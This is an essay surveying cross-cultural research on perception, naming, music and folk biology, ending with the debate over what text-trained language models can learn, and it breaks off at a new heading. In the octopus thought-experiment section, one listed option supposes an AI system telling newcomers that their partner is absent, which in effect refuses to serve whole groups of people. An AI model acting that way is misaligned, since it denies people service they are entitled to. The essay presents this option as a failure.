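Earlier work with the Himba used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. Himba adults saw the illusion less strongly than English adults, and so judged the sizes more accurately. The researchers thought the Himba were concentrating on each detail separately. If so, the difference was partly one of attention. A later study by some of the same researchers reported that Himba who had visited a town even once saw the illusion more strongly. Amir and Firestone point out that these people had chosen to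 go, some for their health, and that the number of visits made no difference. If being in town gradually changed how people see, the effect should have been larger for those who went more often.

*Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a conference abstract by Kroupin's group, presents the Himba results as a reply to Amir and Firestone, but the two sides mostly make different claims, and both could be right. Amir and Firestone deny that culture creates the basic illusions of length and size. Kroupin and colleagues show that groups disagree sharply about several other drawings.

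They disagree about how much the animal studies prove. Kroupin and colleagues warn that caged animals and aquarium fish also live among right angles, and that machines trained on pictures of cities are exposed to them too. Amir and Firestone had anticipated the point about fish. The guppies grew up with gravel and plants behind transparent walls and could never have seen an outside corner from inside a tank, yet they behaved as if both arrowheads and tails changed the length of a line. Amir and Firestone have the stronger argument about the Müller-Lyer illusion. The café wall result is harder to dismiss, and nobody in this dispute has yet tested it on guppies or newly sighted children.

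### Fish and the water around them

The best-known work on attention compares East Asians with North Americans. Masuda and Nisbett (2001), in *Attending Holistically Versus Analytically*, showed animated underwater scenes to 36 American and 41 Japanese students. According to the University of Alberta's *The "Michigan Fish" Task*, students watched each of the eight scenes twice, for about 20 seconds, before describing it from memory. Both groups talked about the big bright fish, but the Japanese students reported 60% more about the background, such as rocks, plants and the colour of the water.

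A second test measured memory rather than what people chose to mention. Students saw wild animals in natural settings and later had to pick out the animals they had seen, some of them against new backgrounds. Masuda reports in *Cultural Effects on Visual Perception* that the Japanese students did worse than the Americans, especially when the background had changed. He takes this to mean that the Japanese students had stored animal and background together. In an eye-tracking study, Chinese participants also moved their eyes to the background more often than Americans did.

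Richard Nisbett and his colleagues built a broad theory on such results. In *Culture and systems of thought* (2001), they describe East Asians as holistic, attending to the whole field and looking for causes there, and Westerners as analytic, attending to the object and its category. They trace the contrast, more speculatively, to different social systems. The theory also covers how people group things and explain events, which has more to do with mental models than with the senses.

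Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, proposed grammar as a simpler cause. They suspected that Japanese grammar leads speakers to set out the background early in a sentence, so people preparing to describe a picture in Japanese pay more attention to the background. Chinese grammar works differently. If a shared East Asian culture were responsible, Japanese and Chinese speakers should describe pictures in much the same way, but they did not. An apparent difference in perception may therefore come from how people expect to describe what they see.

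Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014) found something similar when they redid the underwater scenes with brighter, more noticeable fish. Japanese and Canadian participants looked at the moving fish in much the same way when they only had to watch, but differed when they had to tell a story about what they saw. Masuda had worked on the original study, so he had little reason to understate the effect.

Other attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Evans and colleagues (2009) tracked the eyes of Chinese and American participants as they looked at scenes, and found no real difference in either eye movements or memory. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, a preregistered replication of three visual tasks, describes the evidence as inconsistent and many of the earlier samples as small. (Preregistered means that the researchers committed themselves to a method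 and analysis before collecting data, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis works.)

The broadest check so far, *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (Cao, Carstensen and colleagues, 2022), repeated 12 well-known tasks online with large samples of Chinese and American adults. Most of the expected differences did not appear, and two tasks gave the opposite of the expected result. The two groups saw the Ebbinghaus illusion about equally. But when people described a picture from memory, the Chinese participants said more about the background and the Americans more about the main object. Michael Frank, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the differences that did appear tended to involve verbal descriptions and slow, effortful reasoning. *Cognitive diversity in context* reports a similar study of 240 American and Chinese children aged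 3 to 12. Three of its four tasks showed a difference between the groups, and each had its own pattern of change with age.

The fish result holds up, at least as a finding about description. People in different places leave out different things when they describe a scene, which matters a good deal for anyone who learns about the scene from their words. The evidence that they see or remember scenes differently is much weaker. Chinese and American adults who do experiments online probably have similar experience with computers and tests, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the remaining differences, but language could.

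### Words for colours and smells

Naming is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can hold up a sample and ask what it is. Colour has been studied most. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour words, which do not separate blue from green but do separate *nol*, a bluish green, from *wor*, a yellowish one. In a memory experiment Masuda describes, Berinmo speakers did better with coloured chips that straddled the boundary between nol and wor, while English speakers did better with chips that straddled the boundary between blue and green.

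A word can also speed up a judgement that needs no memory. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. Russian speakers who were shown one blue and asked which of two others matched it answered faster when those two had different names. English speakers got no such advantage. The gain in speed was small, and English speakers had no trouble telling the blues apart. Languages also don't divide colours at random, since their colour boundaries overlap by about 75%.

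In *Odors are expressible in language, as long as you speak the right language*, Majid and Burenhult (2014) tested whether people can put smells into words, which European philosophers and psychologists long believed nobody could do. They studied the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the forests of the Malay Peninsula, whose language has about a dozen verbs that describe kinds of smell without naming a source. One covers the smells of petrol, smoke and bat droppings, among other things, and another describes a bloody smell that attracts tigers.

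Ten Jahai men and ten American men named 80 colour chips and 12 smells from a scratch-and-sniff test. The study measured how much speakers of the same language agreed on the names. The Jahai agreed about as well on smells as on colours. The Americans agreed far better on colours, and gave long, hesitant answers about smells as common as cinnamon. The smell test was designed for Americans, which should have given them the advantage, so familiarity with the smells is ruled out as the reason the Jahai did well. However, people choosing from a dozen general words, as the Jahai did, will agree by chance more often than people choosing from the names of all the foods and cleaning products they know, as the Americans did. The Jahai may also agree on names without being any better at telling smells apart.

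In *Hunter-Gatherer Olfaction Is Special*, Majid and Kruspe (2018) tested whether language or way of life explains how easily people name smells. They compared about 20 people from each of two other peoples of the peninsula, who speak closely related languages. The Semaq Beri, who hunt and gather, named smells as easily as colours. The Semelai, who grow rice and collect forest goods to trade, found smells much harder to name. Both groups live in the rainforest and speak languages from the same family, so these factors alone don't make smells easy to name. Western-style schooling is also an unlikely explanation for the difference, since neither group is Western.

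Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) then asked in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* whether every language favours the same senses. They had 313 speakers of 20 languages, including three sign languages, describe colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. English speakers agreed most on how to describe sights, as European scholars would have predicted. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed almost perfectly on tastes, and speakers of Umpila, an Aboriginal Australian language, agreed most on smells. In most of the languages speakers agreed little on smells, but no single ranking of the senses held across all 20.

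Local crafts and music partly explained the pattern. Communities that made patterned pottery agreed more on how to describe shapes, and those with specialist musicians agreed more on how to describe sounds, even though the people tested were not the musicians. These are correlations across 20 places that differ in many other ways, but they are some of the more direct evidence that practice shapes what a language can easily express.

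None of this shows that the Jahai can smell something the Dutch or Americans can't. For *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) filmed 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch people as they sniffed and named smells. The Jahai used their general smell words and the Dutch named sources, such as lemon, but both groups' faces showed the same first reactions. Arshamian and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine non-Western groups to rank ten smells by pleasantness. Culture accounted for only 6% of the variation in their rankings, the molecule for 41% and personal taste for 54%. On this evidence, groups differ very little in which smells they like, though they differ greatly in how well they talk about them.

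### Chords and rhythms

Musical preferences vary more between groups. Western listeners generally find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others harsh, or dissonant. Because the notes in consonant combinations have frequencies in simple ratios, many people have supposed that the preference is built into human hearing.

McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, asked five groups to rate how pleasant they found various chords. The groups were the Tsimane', farmers and foragers in the Bolivian rainforest who sing one line at a time and have no tradition of harmony; people in a nearby town; people in the capital, La Paz; and Americans with and without musical training. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. Bolivians in the town and the city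 slightly preferred consonance, Americans without musical training preferred it more strongly, and American musicians had the strongest preference.

The Tsimane' seem to have understood the task, although they had less schooling and less experience of rating things than the Americans. They rated laughter above gasps and, like the Americans, disliked the rough, buzzing quality of some sounds. They could also tell consonant chords from dissonant ones, but did not prefer the consonant ones. The most likely reason is that they have had less contact with Western music, though people in La Paz differ from them in many other ways too.

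A later experiment by McPherson and colleagues (2020) separated hearing from liking more clearly by asking people whether two notes played together were one sound or two. Both Americans and Tsimane' mistook consonant pairs for a single sound more often than dissonant ones. The two groups therefore share something in how they hear these notes, though only the Americans have come to prefer the consonant pairs.

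*Commonality and variation in mental representations of music revealed by a cross-cultural comparison of rhythm priors in 15 countries* (Jacoby et al., 2024) reports a rhythm experiment with more than 900 people in 39 groups. Each person heard a short repeating rhythm with random gaps between the clicks and tapped along. The computer then played the person's taps back as the next rhythm to copy, and repeated this several times. Small errors accumulate with each repetition and move the rhythm towards whatever the person's mind treats as normal. Participants don't have to describe or rate anything, so language is much less of a problem.

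In every group, people's tapping drifted towards rhythms whose gaps stand in simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2. The most important ratios varied between groups and often matched the local music. This is evidence about perception more than liking, though habits of hand movement may also affect tapping. People everywhere seem to sort rhythms into a few simple types, and the music they grow up with influences which types those are.

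University students in different countries resembled one another far more than the full set of groups did, as did online participants, probably because they hear much of the same music. A study that recruited only students or internet users would therefore have badly underestimated how much rhythm differs around the world.

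## Studies of how groups organise what they know

Two people who have fished the same river for forty years will recognise the same fish and know them equally well, but may group them differently because they have different mental models. One might group trout with the small shiners that live in the same fast water, while the other groups trout with the fish worth catching and shiners with the bait.

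Much of the best evidence on such differences comes from north-central Wisconsin. The Menominee, a Native American nation, have a reservation there that is almost all forest. European Americans farm, hunt and fish in neighbouring Shawano County. In *Cultural Mosaics and Mental Models of Nature*, Bang, Medin and Atran (2007) review years of research with both communities. They explain the results by "framework theories", broad assumptions about what is relevant and what needs explaining, such as the assumption that people are part of nature.

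### Bees, bears and people

In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Carey showed children in Boston a picture of a person, a dog or a bee and told them it had something unfamiliar inside, such as an omentum. She later asked which other things had one. Children of four and five generalised more readily from people than from dogs or bees. They even thought a bug more likely to share a property with a person than with a bee. Carey concluded that young children understand animals by comparing them with people, and have to rebuild their ideas about biology as they grow up. But nearly all the children in this line of research lived in North American cities.

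Medin and Atran's team gave a similar task to city children from Boston, most of them European American, to rural European American children in Wisconsin, and to rural Menominee children. Bang and colleagues report that even the youngest children in both rural groups generalised by biological similarity, and did so more readily from a wolf than from a person to other mammals. Since both rural groups did this, the human-centred pattern probably comes partly from city children's lack of close contact with animals and plants.

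The rural groups also differed from each other. European American children often refused to extend a property from an animal to people, saying that "people are not animals". Menominee children were much less likely to say this, and generalised about as readily from animals to people as from people to animals. In the Menominee creation story people come from the bear, and even the youngest children know the clans, which have animal names.

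Some children reasoned that a bear might have the same substance inside as a bee, because the bee might sting the bear or the bear might eat the bee's honey. This reasoning was common among Menominee children of all ages but only among the oldest rural European American children, and the researchers never saw it in city children.

The three-way comparison therefore only partly separates contact with nature from cultural teaching, because the two rural groups may not have had the same contact with nature. Menominee children live in a forest and know fishing and berry-picking before they start school, whereas Shawano County is mostly farmland with patches of wood. The older European American children's answers suggest that experience can eventually lead children to the same kind of reasoning.

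Later experiments suggested a larger role for culture. Medin, ojalehto and colleagues (2013), in *Culture and Epistemologies*, explain that children answer differently if they have heard about several animals instead of just one, as in Carey's study. The team returned to her design, using two puppets that disagreed so that each child could settle the argument. City five-year-olds showed the human-centred pattern, but city three-year-olds did not, nor did rural four- and five-year-olds from either community. City three-year-olds have had even less contact with animals than city five-year-olds, so lack of contact can't be the whole explanation. City children seem to pick up the human-centred view between three and five, perhaps from stories and films in which animals behave like people.

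In another study, researchers asked 17 Menominee and 15 rural European American children, aged five to seven, how the plants and animals in 30 pairs of pictures were related. All the children mentioned shared habitats, which the pictures showed. The Menominee children said more about who eats whom and about needs such as water and sunlight. Six of them also imitated an animal's sound without prompting, which none of the European American children did.

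### Sorting fish

One might expect adults who fish the same waters to agree more than children do, because people in very different places sort plants and animals in broadly similar ways, and experts with the same goals should become more alike with practice. In Guatemala, the same team had found that three groups living in one stretch of rainforest understood it differently. One group thought that plants and animals help each other, while the other two denied that animals help plants. But the first group was native to the area and the others had moved there, so the natives might simply have known the forest better.

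For *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues (2006) therefore matched their groups for experience. They recruited 16 Menominee and 16 European American experts whom other local people had recommended. The Menominee had fished for 44 years on average and the European Americans for 37.5, and the groups did not differ significantly in age, experience or education. Both fished rivers and lakes all year round with live bait, flies and lures. Their goals differed somewhat, with the Menominee caring more about food and the European Americans more about sport, especially catching muskie, the largest game fish in the area.

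Each expert received cards naming 44 local fish species and put "the fish that go together by nature" into as many groups as they liked. They explained each group, then combined groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones until further combining or splitting no longer made sense to them. The table shows the kinds of reasons they gave.

| Reason for grouping fish | Menominee experts | European American experts |
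|---|---|---|
| Type or appearance, such as the bass family | 33% | 62% |
| Ecology, such as river fish or bottom feeders | 40% | 6% |
| Human purposes, such as game fish or garbage fish | 27% | 32% |

The two communities differed less in how they grouped the fish than in the reasons they gave, though the Menominee sorting did reflect habitat. The Menominee placed trout closer to suckers and baitfish, which often live in the same water, than to the more desirable fish. Twelve of the 16 European Americans made a group of undesirable or "garbage" fish, compared with five of the Menominee. Less expert Menominee fishers also tended to sort by habitat.

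### The same question asked more slowly

The team then chose 21 of the species and asked experts, for each of the 210 possible pairs, whether either fish affects the other and, if so, how. They allowed about ten seconds per pair. Bang and colleagues looked at the relations that at least 70% of either group reported. Both groups reported 85% of these, only the Menominee reported another 14%, and only the European Americans reported the remaining 1%.

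The European American experts usually said that muskie eat northern pike, a smaller predator from the same family. Menominee experts said so too, but added that pike hatch about two weeks earlier, so young pike eat young muskie. Medin, ojalehto and colleagues recall that more than one European American expert had mentioned this in conversation, so those experts evidently knew it but had not thought of it during the task.

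Nearly two years later, the researchers asked again about 34 of the pairs and allowed about 30 seconds for each. The table shows how many relations each group reported for these pairs.

| Task | Menominee experts | European American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, as part of the 210 pairs | 28 | 17 |
| Slow, 34 pairs only | 32 | 29 |

The remaining difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Most of the change was among the European Americans, who now talked about spawning and young fish as well as adults. The groups also agreed when the researchers asked experts to sort fish by habitat.

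Bang and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ more in how they organise their knowledge than in what they know. The slow task is good evidence for this, because extra time would not have helped people who lacked the knowledge. The task doesn't prove that both groups know the same things, since the Menominee experts may have had few relations left to add with only 34 pairs to discuss, which would have narrowed the gap even if they knew more. But the European Americans could say far more about the life of these fish than their quick answers suggested.

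So the difference looks more like one of attention than of perception. It still matters in ordinary life, where people make most decisions without a researcher giving them more time to think. It also affects what they leave on record. Anyone who had collected only the quick answers would have underestimated how much the European American experts knew about young fish.

The fish studies complicate the claim that groups think differently because they learn through experience. Both groups had learned about fish largely by catching them, using the same methods in similar waters, yet they organised that knowledge differently. Medin, Ross and colleagues conclude that similar activities do not necessarily lead people to similar ideas. The difference must come partly from something other than the fishing itself, such as what people want from it, what they do in the rest of their lives, or what their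 elders told them. These possible sources include spoken teaching as well as experience.

### Measuring agreement without an answer key

To compare groups in this way, researchers need to know how much each group's members agree. An anthropologist who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious will get conflicting answers and usually has no list of correct answers to check them against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced the cultural consensus model, which estimates both the group's answers and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement alone.

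It assumes that the same answers are correct for everyone, where "correct" means correct according to the culture. It also assumes that people answer independently of one another, and that each person has a fixed competence, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question rather than guessing.

Suppose two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.7 answer a long list of true-or-false questions. Both know the answer to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of them, and always match on those. On the other 44% at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time, which adds 22%. Altogether they should give matching answers to 78% of the questions. The same reasoning gives a general rule for questions with two choices:

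2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = (first person's competence) × (second person's competence)

Here, 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56, as it should.

Two people's answers give only the product of their competences, but adding a third person makes it possible to work out each competence separately. Suppose Awa and Binta match on 78% of questions, Awa and Coumba on 70%, and Binta and Coumba on 67.5%. The rule gives products of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is Awa's competence squared, so hers is 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.40 by 0.8 then gives 0.7 for Binta and 0.5 for Coumba. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer finds the competences that fit best.

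The researcher can then work out the likely answers by giving more weight to people who know more. If someone with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is about 86%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions to which the researchers knew the answers. The competences estimated from agreement among the students alone correlated at 0.93 with those based on their actual scores. The method recovered every answer except the name of the star of *Spartacus*, which most of the students wrongly believed was Burton. Even four students, two of whom knew little, were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers.

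The *Spartacus* mistake shows that the method can establish truths that depend on what people accept, but not facts that are independent of it. If everybody round a bowl of ceebu jën agrees that it is rude to sit with a knee up, then it is rude, but they could all agree about what a fish eats and still be wrong.

A group may also have no consensus. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy* reports that members of a fishing community in north-east Brazil did not agree on how to classify fish. Most grouped them by appearance, but some used flavour, market value or how hard the fish were to catch. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* questions whether individual competence scores always reflect real differences in knowledge, since some people may agree more with the rest by luck.

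### Finding groups within a consensus

Medin, Ross and colleagues adapted the method to compare how people sorted the 44 fish instead of how they answered questions. They found a strong consensus across all 32 experts. A single shared pattern accounted for just over 57% of the variation and was 7.6 times as strong as the next. Atran, Medin and Ross write in *The Cultural Mind* that a ratio of three to one is usually enough to count as a consensus. From this result alone, a researcher would have concluded that both groups had the same model of fish.

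The next step is to measure residual agreement, which is how much more or less two people agree than the consensus predicts. If one person's sorting agrees with the consensus at 0.9 and another's at 0.8, they should agree with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they agree at 0.80 instead, they share something that the consensus leaves out. When people in one group consistently agree with each other more than the consensus predicts, and more than they do with outsiders, they form a subgroup.

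Medin, Ross and colleagues conclude that the Menominee experts and the European Americans shared one model of fish, but that only the Menominee also shared a way of organising fish by ecology. This is much more accurate than saying that the two groups think alike or that they think differently.

The same method can find subgroups within a single culture. When American tree experts sorted local trees, they broadly agreed, but their remaining differences followed their jobs as landscapers, park maintenance workers or taxonomists. Among the Aguaruna of the Amazon, who grow many varieties of manioc, people from the same family or residential group agreed with each other on the plants' names more than the overall consensus predicted.

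### What parents value and families do

In *Shared Mental Models*, the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North (1994) offered a general explanation of why people in one group might organise the world alike. They argued that nobody can learn enough from personal experience to make sense of a complicated world, so people borrow ideas from those around them, and those who share a background and talk to one another end up with similar models. The essay is mainly about ideologies and political institutions, and it doesn't test the explanation. But the explanation fits the fish experts well, since two men can fish the same lake and learn different lessons from it because they talk it over with different people.

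To find evidence of what people pass on, Bang and colleagues asked 12 Menominee and 12 European American adults, most of them parents of children in the earlier studies, what their children or grandchildren should learn about nature and the biological world. Nine of the Menominee and two of the European Americans expressed spiritual, traditional or holistic ideas, for example that everything is related. Nine European Americans and three Menominee said more generally that they wanted children to like or enjoy nature. Nearly everyone thought people should respect nature, but the European Americans talked about protecting it, while the Menominee were more likely to say that people are part of it.

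The samples are so small that if two people in each group had answered differently, the contrast in spiritual, traditional and holistic ideas would have been seven against four, which could easily be chance. The researchers also combined three of their 11 categories to get this contrast. The result is more believable because it fits the findings on the children and fish experts, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

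A survey asked 27 Menominee and 22 European American adults and children about their outdoor activities. Four coders, two Menominee and two European American, judged how central nature was to each activity. Nature is central to fishing or picking berries, for instance, but only the background to baseball or snowmobiling. The two groups reported about the same number of activities overall, but the Menominee reported more in which nature was central, and the European Americans more in which it was the background.

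This makes experience part of the explanation again, since a child who spends the autumn gathering wild rice learns to notice different things from one who spends it playing football. But the survey can't show whether activities like gathering rice lead people to see themselves as part of nature, or whether people who already see themselves that way choose such activities. The survey's list of activities may also have exaggerated the difference. The researchers drew it up with people from both communities, but it included gathering wild rice, ginseng and medicinal plants, which are probably more common on the reservation.

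The team asked adults to describe their last fishing trip, or one they remembered well, and counted how many words they said before mentioning a fish. The median was 27 words for European Americans and 83 for Native Americans, some of whom lived in cities. Several Menominee adults never mentioned a fish.

### Worldviews in pictures

People also put their assumptions about nature into pictures, usually without meaning to. *The cultural side of science communication* (Northwestern University, 2014) reports that Medin and Bang searched Google Images for "ecosystems" and found that 98% of the pictures had no people in them. Medin attributed this to a European American assumption that people are not part of ecosystems. One search term in one language is weak evidence, and many of the pictures may have been school diagrams copied from one another. But a child doing homework or a computer program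 learning what an ecosystem looks like would have found the same pictures.

Children's books offer a fairer comparison, because researchers can choose books by Native and non-Native authors and score them in the same way. Medin, ojalehto and colleagues report that 67% of the Native American books had pictures showing the scene from over a character's shoulder or through its eyes, compared with 27% of the non-Native books. The character was often an animal. In a separate analysis of the words in 44 books of each kind, the Native authors wrote more about rivers, rocks, seasons and local animals. They also mentioned grandmothers, uncles and other extended family more often, but both groups mentioned parents, brothers and sisters about equally often.

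Such books may influence children as well as reflect their authors. *Humans (really) are animals* reports that reading picture books affects how urban five-year-olds see the relation between people and other animals. It also cites research finding that American storybooks showed excited characters more often than Taiwanese ones did, and that reading these books affected which activities children preferred.

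Readers bring assumptions to pictures too. Medin and his colleagues removed the words from a true story about a coyote and a badger hunting together, and asked people to tell the story from the pictures. Among the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama, 77% described the animals as cooperating, compared with 23% of American undergraduates. Half of the undergraduates described them as competing, compared with 5% of the Ngöbe. When the researchers presented the results in the village, one Ngöbe colleague compared the animals to two people who pool their money to buy something neither could afford alone. The two groups differ in schooling and age as well as culture, but everyone saw the same pictures, so their different interpretations evidently did not come from the pictures alone.

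*Nature as a living presence* compared drawings by Tupinambá children in Brazil and children in New York. The researchers expected the Indigenous children to portray nature as more alive. The Tupinambá children's drawings scored higher for liveliness, but the difference was not statistically significant. They drew a greater variety of plants and animals, as one might expect of children who live in the Atlantic Forest.

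### Word meanings in 41 languages

Interviews and sorting tasks take years, so researchers have studied only a few groups this way. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) used text to compare far more groups, examining the words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages.

Words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, so a program can use large collections of text to calculate how close any word is to every other word in the same language. Thompson and colleagues used these measurements to check whether a word and its translation had similar neighbours. If the English word for a fish is close to words for sport, while its translation in another language is close to words for cooking, the two words refer to the same animal but have different associations.

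Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best across languages. Words for plants and animals, everyday actions and man-made objects matched much less well. Numbers have the same strict order in every language, but people can associate a trout with dinner, a river or a trophy, even though it is the same animal everywhere. Meanings also matched better between languages that were historically related, geographically close or spoken by people with similar cultures.

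This gives the Wisconsin findings some support on a much larger scale, although it doesn't measure the same thing. An association in text may reflect what people like to write about rather than how they reason, and the fish experts show how much people can know without mentioning it. The study still shows that some differences between groups appear in writing alone, so a model trained only on text could learn at least those.

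### Turning groups into types

The researchers themselves object to summaries such as "Native Americans think ecologically and European Americans think in categories". Atran, Medin and Ross complain that psychologists often move too quickly from an average in one sample to a claim about "the culture", as if all its members thought alike. They prefer to study how ideas are distributed among people and how they spread. Medin, ojalehto and colleagues say they care more about finding which cultures share a framework than about assigning a framework to each culture. In their view, several frameworks can compete within one culture, and even within one person.

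Their own data give good reasons for caution. The Menominee experts mostly gave non-ecological explanations for how they grouped the fish. The Menominee also varied more among themselves than the European Americans did, and one of them showed almost no agreement with the Menominee consensus. About half of the Menominee experts disapproved of spearing walleye, a popular food fish, during the spawning season, while others defended it. Some European Americans objected to fishing contests because many of the fish die after release.

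Variation within a group is a bigger problem for broader theories. Bennardo (2014), in *The fundamental role of causal models in cultural models of nature*, outlines three possible models of nature. He describes one, in which people, animals, weather and the supernatural form a single whole, as typical of populations whose religion is Buddhism, Confucianism or Shinto. He presents it only as a hypothesis to compare with data from 15 communities around the world. But if 16 fishers from one reservation don't all fit one description, populations that include hundreds of millions of people are very unlikely to.

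Types can also do harm. When the Wisconsin researchers asked Menominee and European American fish experts to rate 17 fishing practices, the two groups largely agreed, and both condemned practices such as selling fish or keeping undersized ones. The researchers then asked each group to predict the other's answers. The Menominee did so accurately, but the European Americans expected the Menominee to approve of practices that both groups condemned.

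In *Epistemological Models and Culture Conflict*, Ross, Medin and Cox (2007) found that the real differences between Menominee and European American hunters were also smaller than the differences people perceived. Some European American hunters believed that the reservation had no hunting rules, or that the Menominee still allowed people to dazzle deer with spotlights at night, which the tribe had banned in 2000. These stereotypes varied with people's own mental models. Among the European American fish experts, those who cared most about catching prestigious game fish had the most mistaken ideas about what the Menominee valued.

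## The argument over what words can carry

Some of the fish experts in Wisconsin could put much more of their knowledge into words when given time. Several philosophers and anthropologists have argued that much of what people know can't be put into words, and computer scientists have made a related argument about language models.

The claim that words can't carry some piece of knowledge may mean one of three things: that no text, however long, could convey it; that nobody has written it down; or that someone could read everything about a practice, such as juggling, and still be unable to do it. In the second case, somebody could still write the knowledge down. The third case is a serious problem for a robot in a kitchen, but a much smaller one for a program that only answers questions about kitchens.

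### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made tacit knowledge a subject of its own, concluding that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, retold in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how. The police used to get round this with the Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness put together a likeness. It worked only because the witness could compare each drawing with a remembered face, and people can't explain how they do that either.

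Still, the witness who had failed with words gave the detective a usable picture through drawings, so this knowledge could be passed on even though it was hard to say. Polanyi also observed that pianists falter when they attend to their fingers. That stops a pianist from describing the movements while playing well, but it wouldn't stop someone else from describing them.

His most ambitious claim was that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. A recipe that says to cook rice until it is done relies on the cook to know when that is. A sentence explaining "done" would help only a reader who could apply it, and the same is true of any further explanation. If he was right, no text is enough without a capable reader, but that leaves open how much of the capability could come from reading. His argument is strongest against older AI programs that looked up written rules in a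 database. Training a language model changes the strengths of connections in a network, rather than producing another list of sentences that a reader must interpret.

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch applied similar reasoning to culture in a 1991 essay, *Language, Anthropology and Cognitive Science*. Farmers in Madagascar could tell within seconds whether a patch of forest would make a good field, which meant weighing up vegetation, slope, soil and water. Bloch argued that nobody could do this so quickly by running through sentences, so people must store the knowledge in some other form. A farmer who explains the choice to an anthropologist has to construct the explanation afterwards.

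This is a good reason to distrust interviews, and so to expect gaps in what anthropologists have written. But text might still convey the knowledge, because the form in which people store something doesn't settle what they could have learned it from. Bloch based his picture of the mind partly on research on neural networks, and language models are neural networks that learn from text.

### The octopus on the cable

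Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), apply the argument to machines. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

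The octopus handles chat about the day without trouble. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" to messages like this, so it sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

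The story illustrates how Bender and Koller define meaning. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what somebody intends to communicate with it. Understanding is working out i from e. The octopus has received thousands of e's but no i's, so it cannot learn which i belongs with which e. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's similar point that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

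The conclusion would follow if expressions contained no information about intentions, but they contain some, because people write about what they wanted, why they said what they said and what happened next. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while a language model's training text includes survival guides. In 2019 Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, an early language model, with the emergency, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Within a few years, chatbots trained on text alone gave sensible advice about bears, although their training went beyond predicting text to include people's ratings of their answers. The bear example therefore shows that two people's small talk lacks the information A needs, but not that all text must lack it.

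Another part of the argument has held up better. If someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it couldn't tell which was which. Even an octopus that had read every book about coconuts would need some way to connect "brown" and "hairy" with what it saw, and text doesn't supply that connection. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, so it doesn't apply to models that have also learned from images.

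Bender and Koller think the octopus can manage small talk because such messages mainly serve a social purpose and needn't refer to anything in particular. But knowing what to say to a neighbour, and when to say "great job", is a large part of knowing a culture, and the octopus is better at this than at working out what "coconut" refers to.

### A third pair of friends

Saha and colleagues add people to the islands. Two pairs of friends from different cultures now take turns using the cable, and each pair has its own history, topics and style. The octopus learns each pair's habits as a separate pattern, without knowing who anyone is, and can impersonate either of the friends on the far island. Then another shipwreck separates a third pair, A3 and B3. Someone on A3's island asks whether B3 is on the other one, but the octopus has never seen a message between them.

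Saha and colleagues consider four responses:

1. It could say that B3 isn't there. To choose this deliberately, it would have to understand what is happening on land. An AI system that behaved this way would be refusing to serve whole groups of people.
2. It could answer in a style it already knows. A3 would find B3 incoherent and might blame the shipwreck, but as more pairs arrived and had the same trouble, people would suspect the cable.
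3. It could alternate between answering and listening at fixed intervals. Saha and colleagues compare this to retraining models on collections of cultural data, and point out that newcomers don't arrive on schedule.
4. It could notice that the pattern is unfamiliar, keep the conversation going for a while, and go back to listening until it has learned enough.

They recommend the last, and call the ability it requires meta-cultural competence.

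Lacking that ability is a different problem from lacking senses. Even if the octopus could walk around both islands and see, smell and taste everything on them, it wouldn't know what A3 and B3 talk about. Neither would the islanders from the first two pairs, who have all the usual senses. If the octopus instead stayed on the sea floor and listened to A3 and B3 for years, it could chat convincingly with A3 without ever having seen a coconut.

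Saha and colleagues seem to accept this. They write that an octopus that listens again whenever it meets something new could gradually serve people from every culture without knowing what culture means above water. That claim is hard to reconcile with their premise that any computational treatment of culture must account for its many modalities. Their thought experiment is a good argument for models that adapt to unfamiliar groups, but it gives no reason to add pictures or sound.

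### Fluency from talk alone

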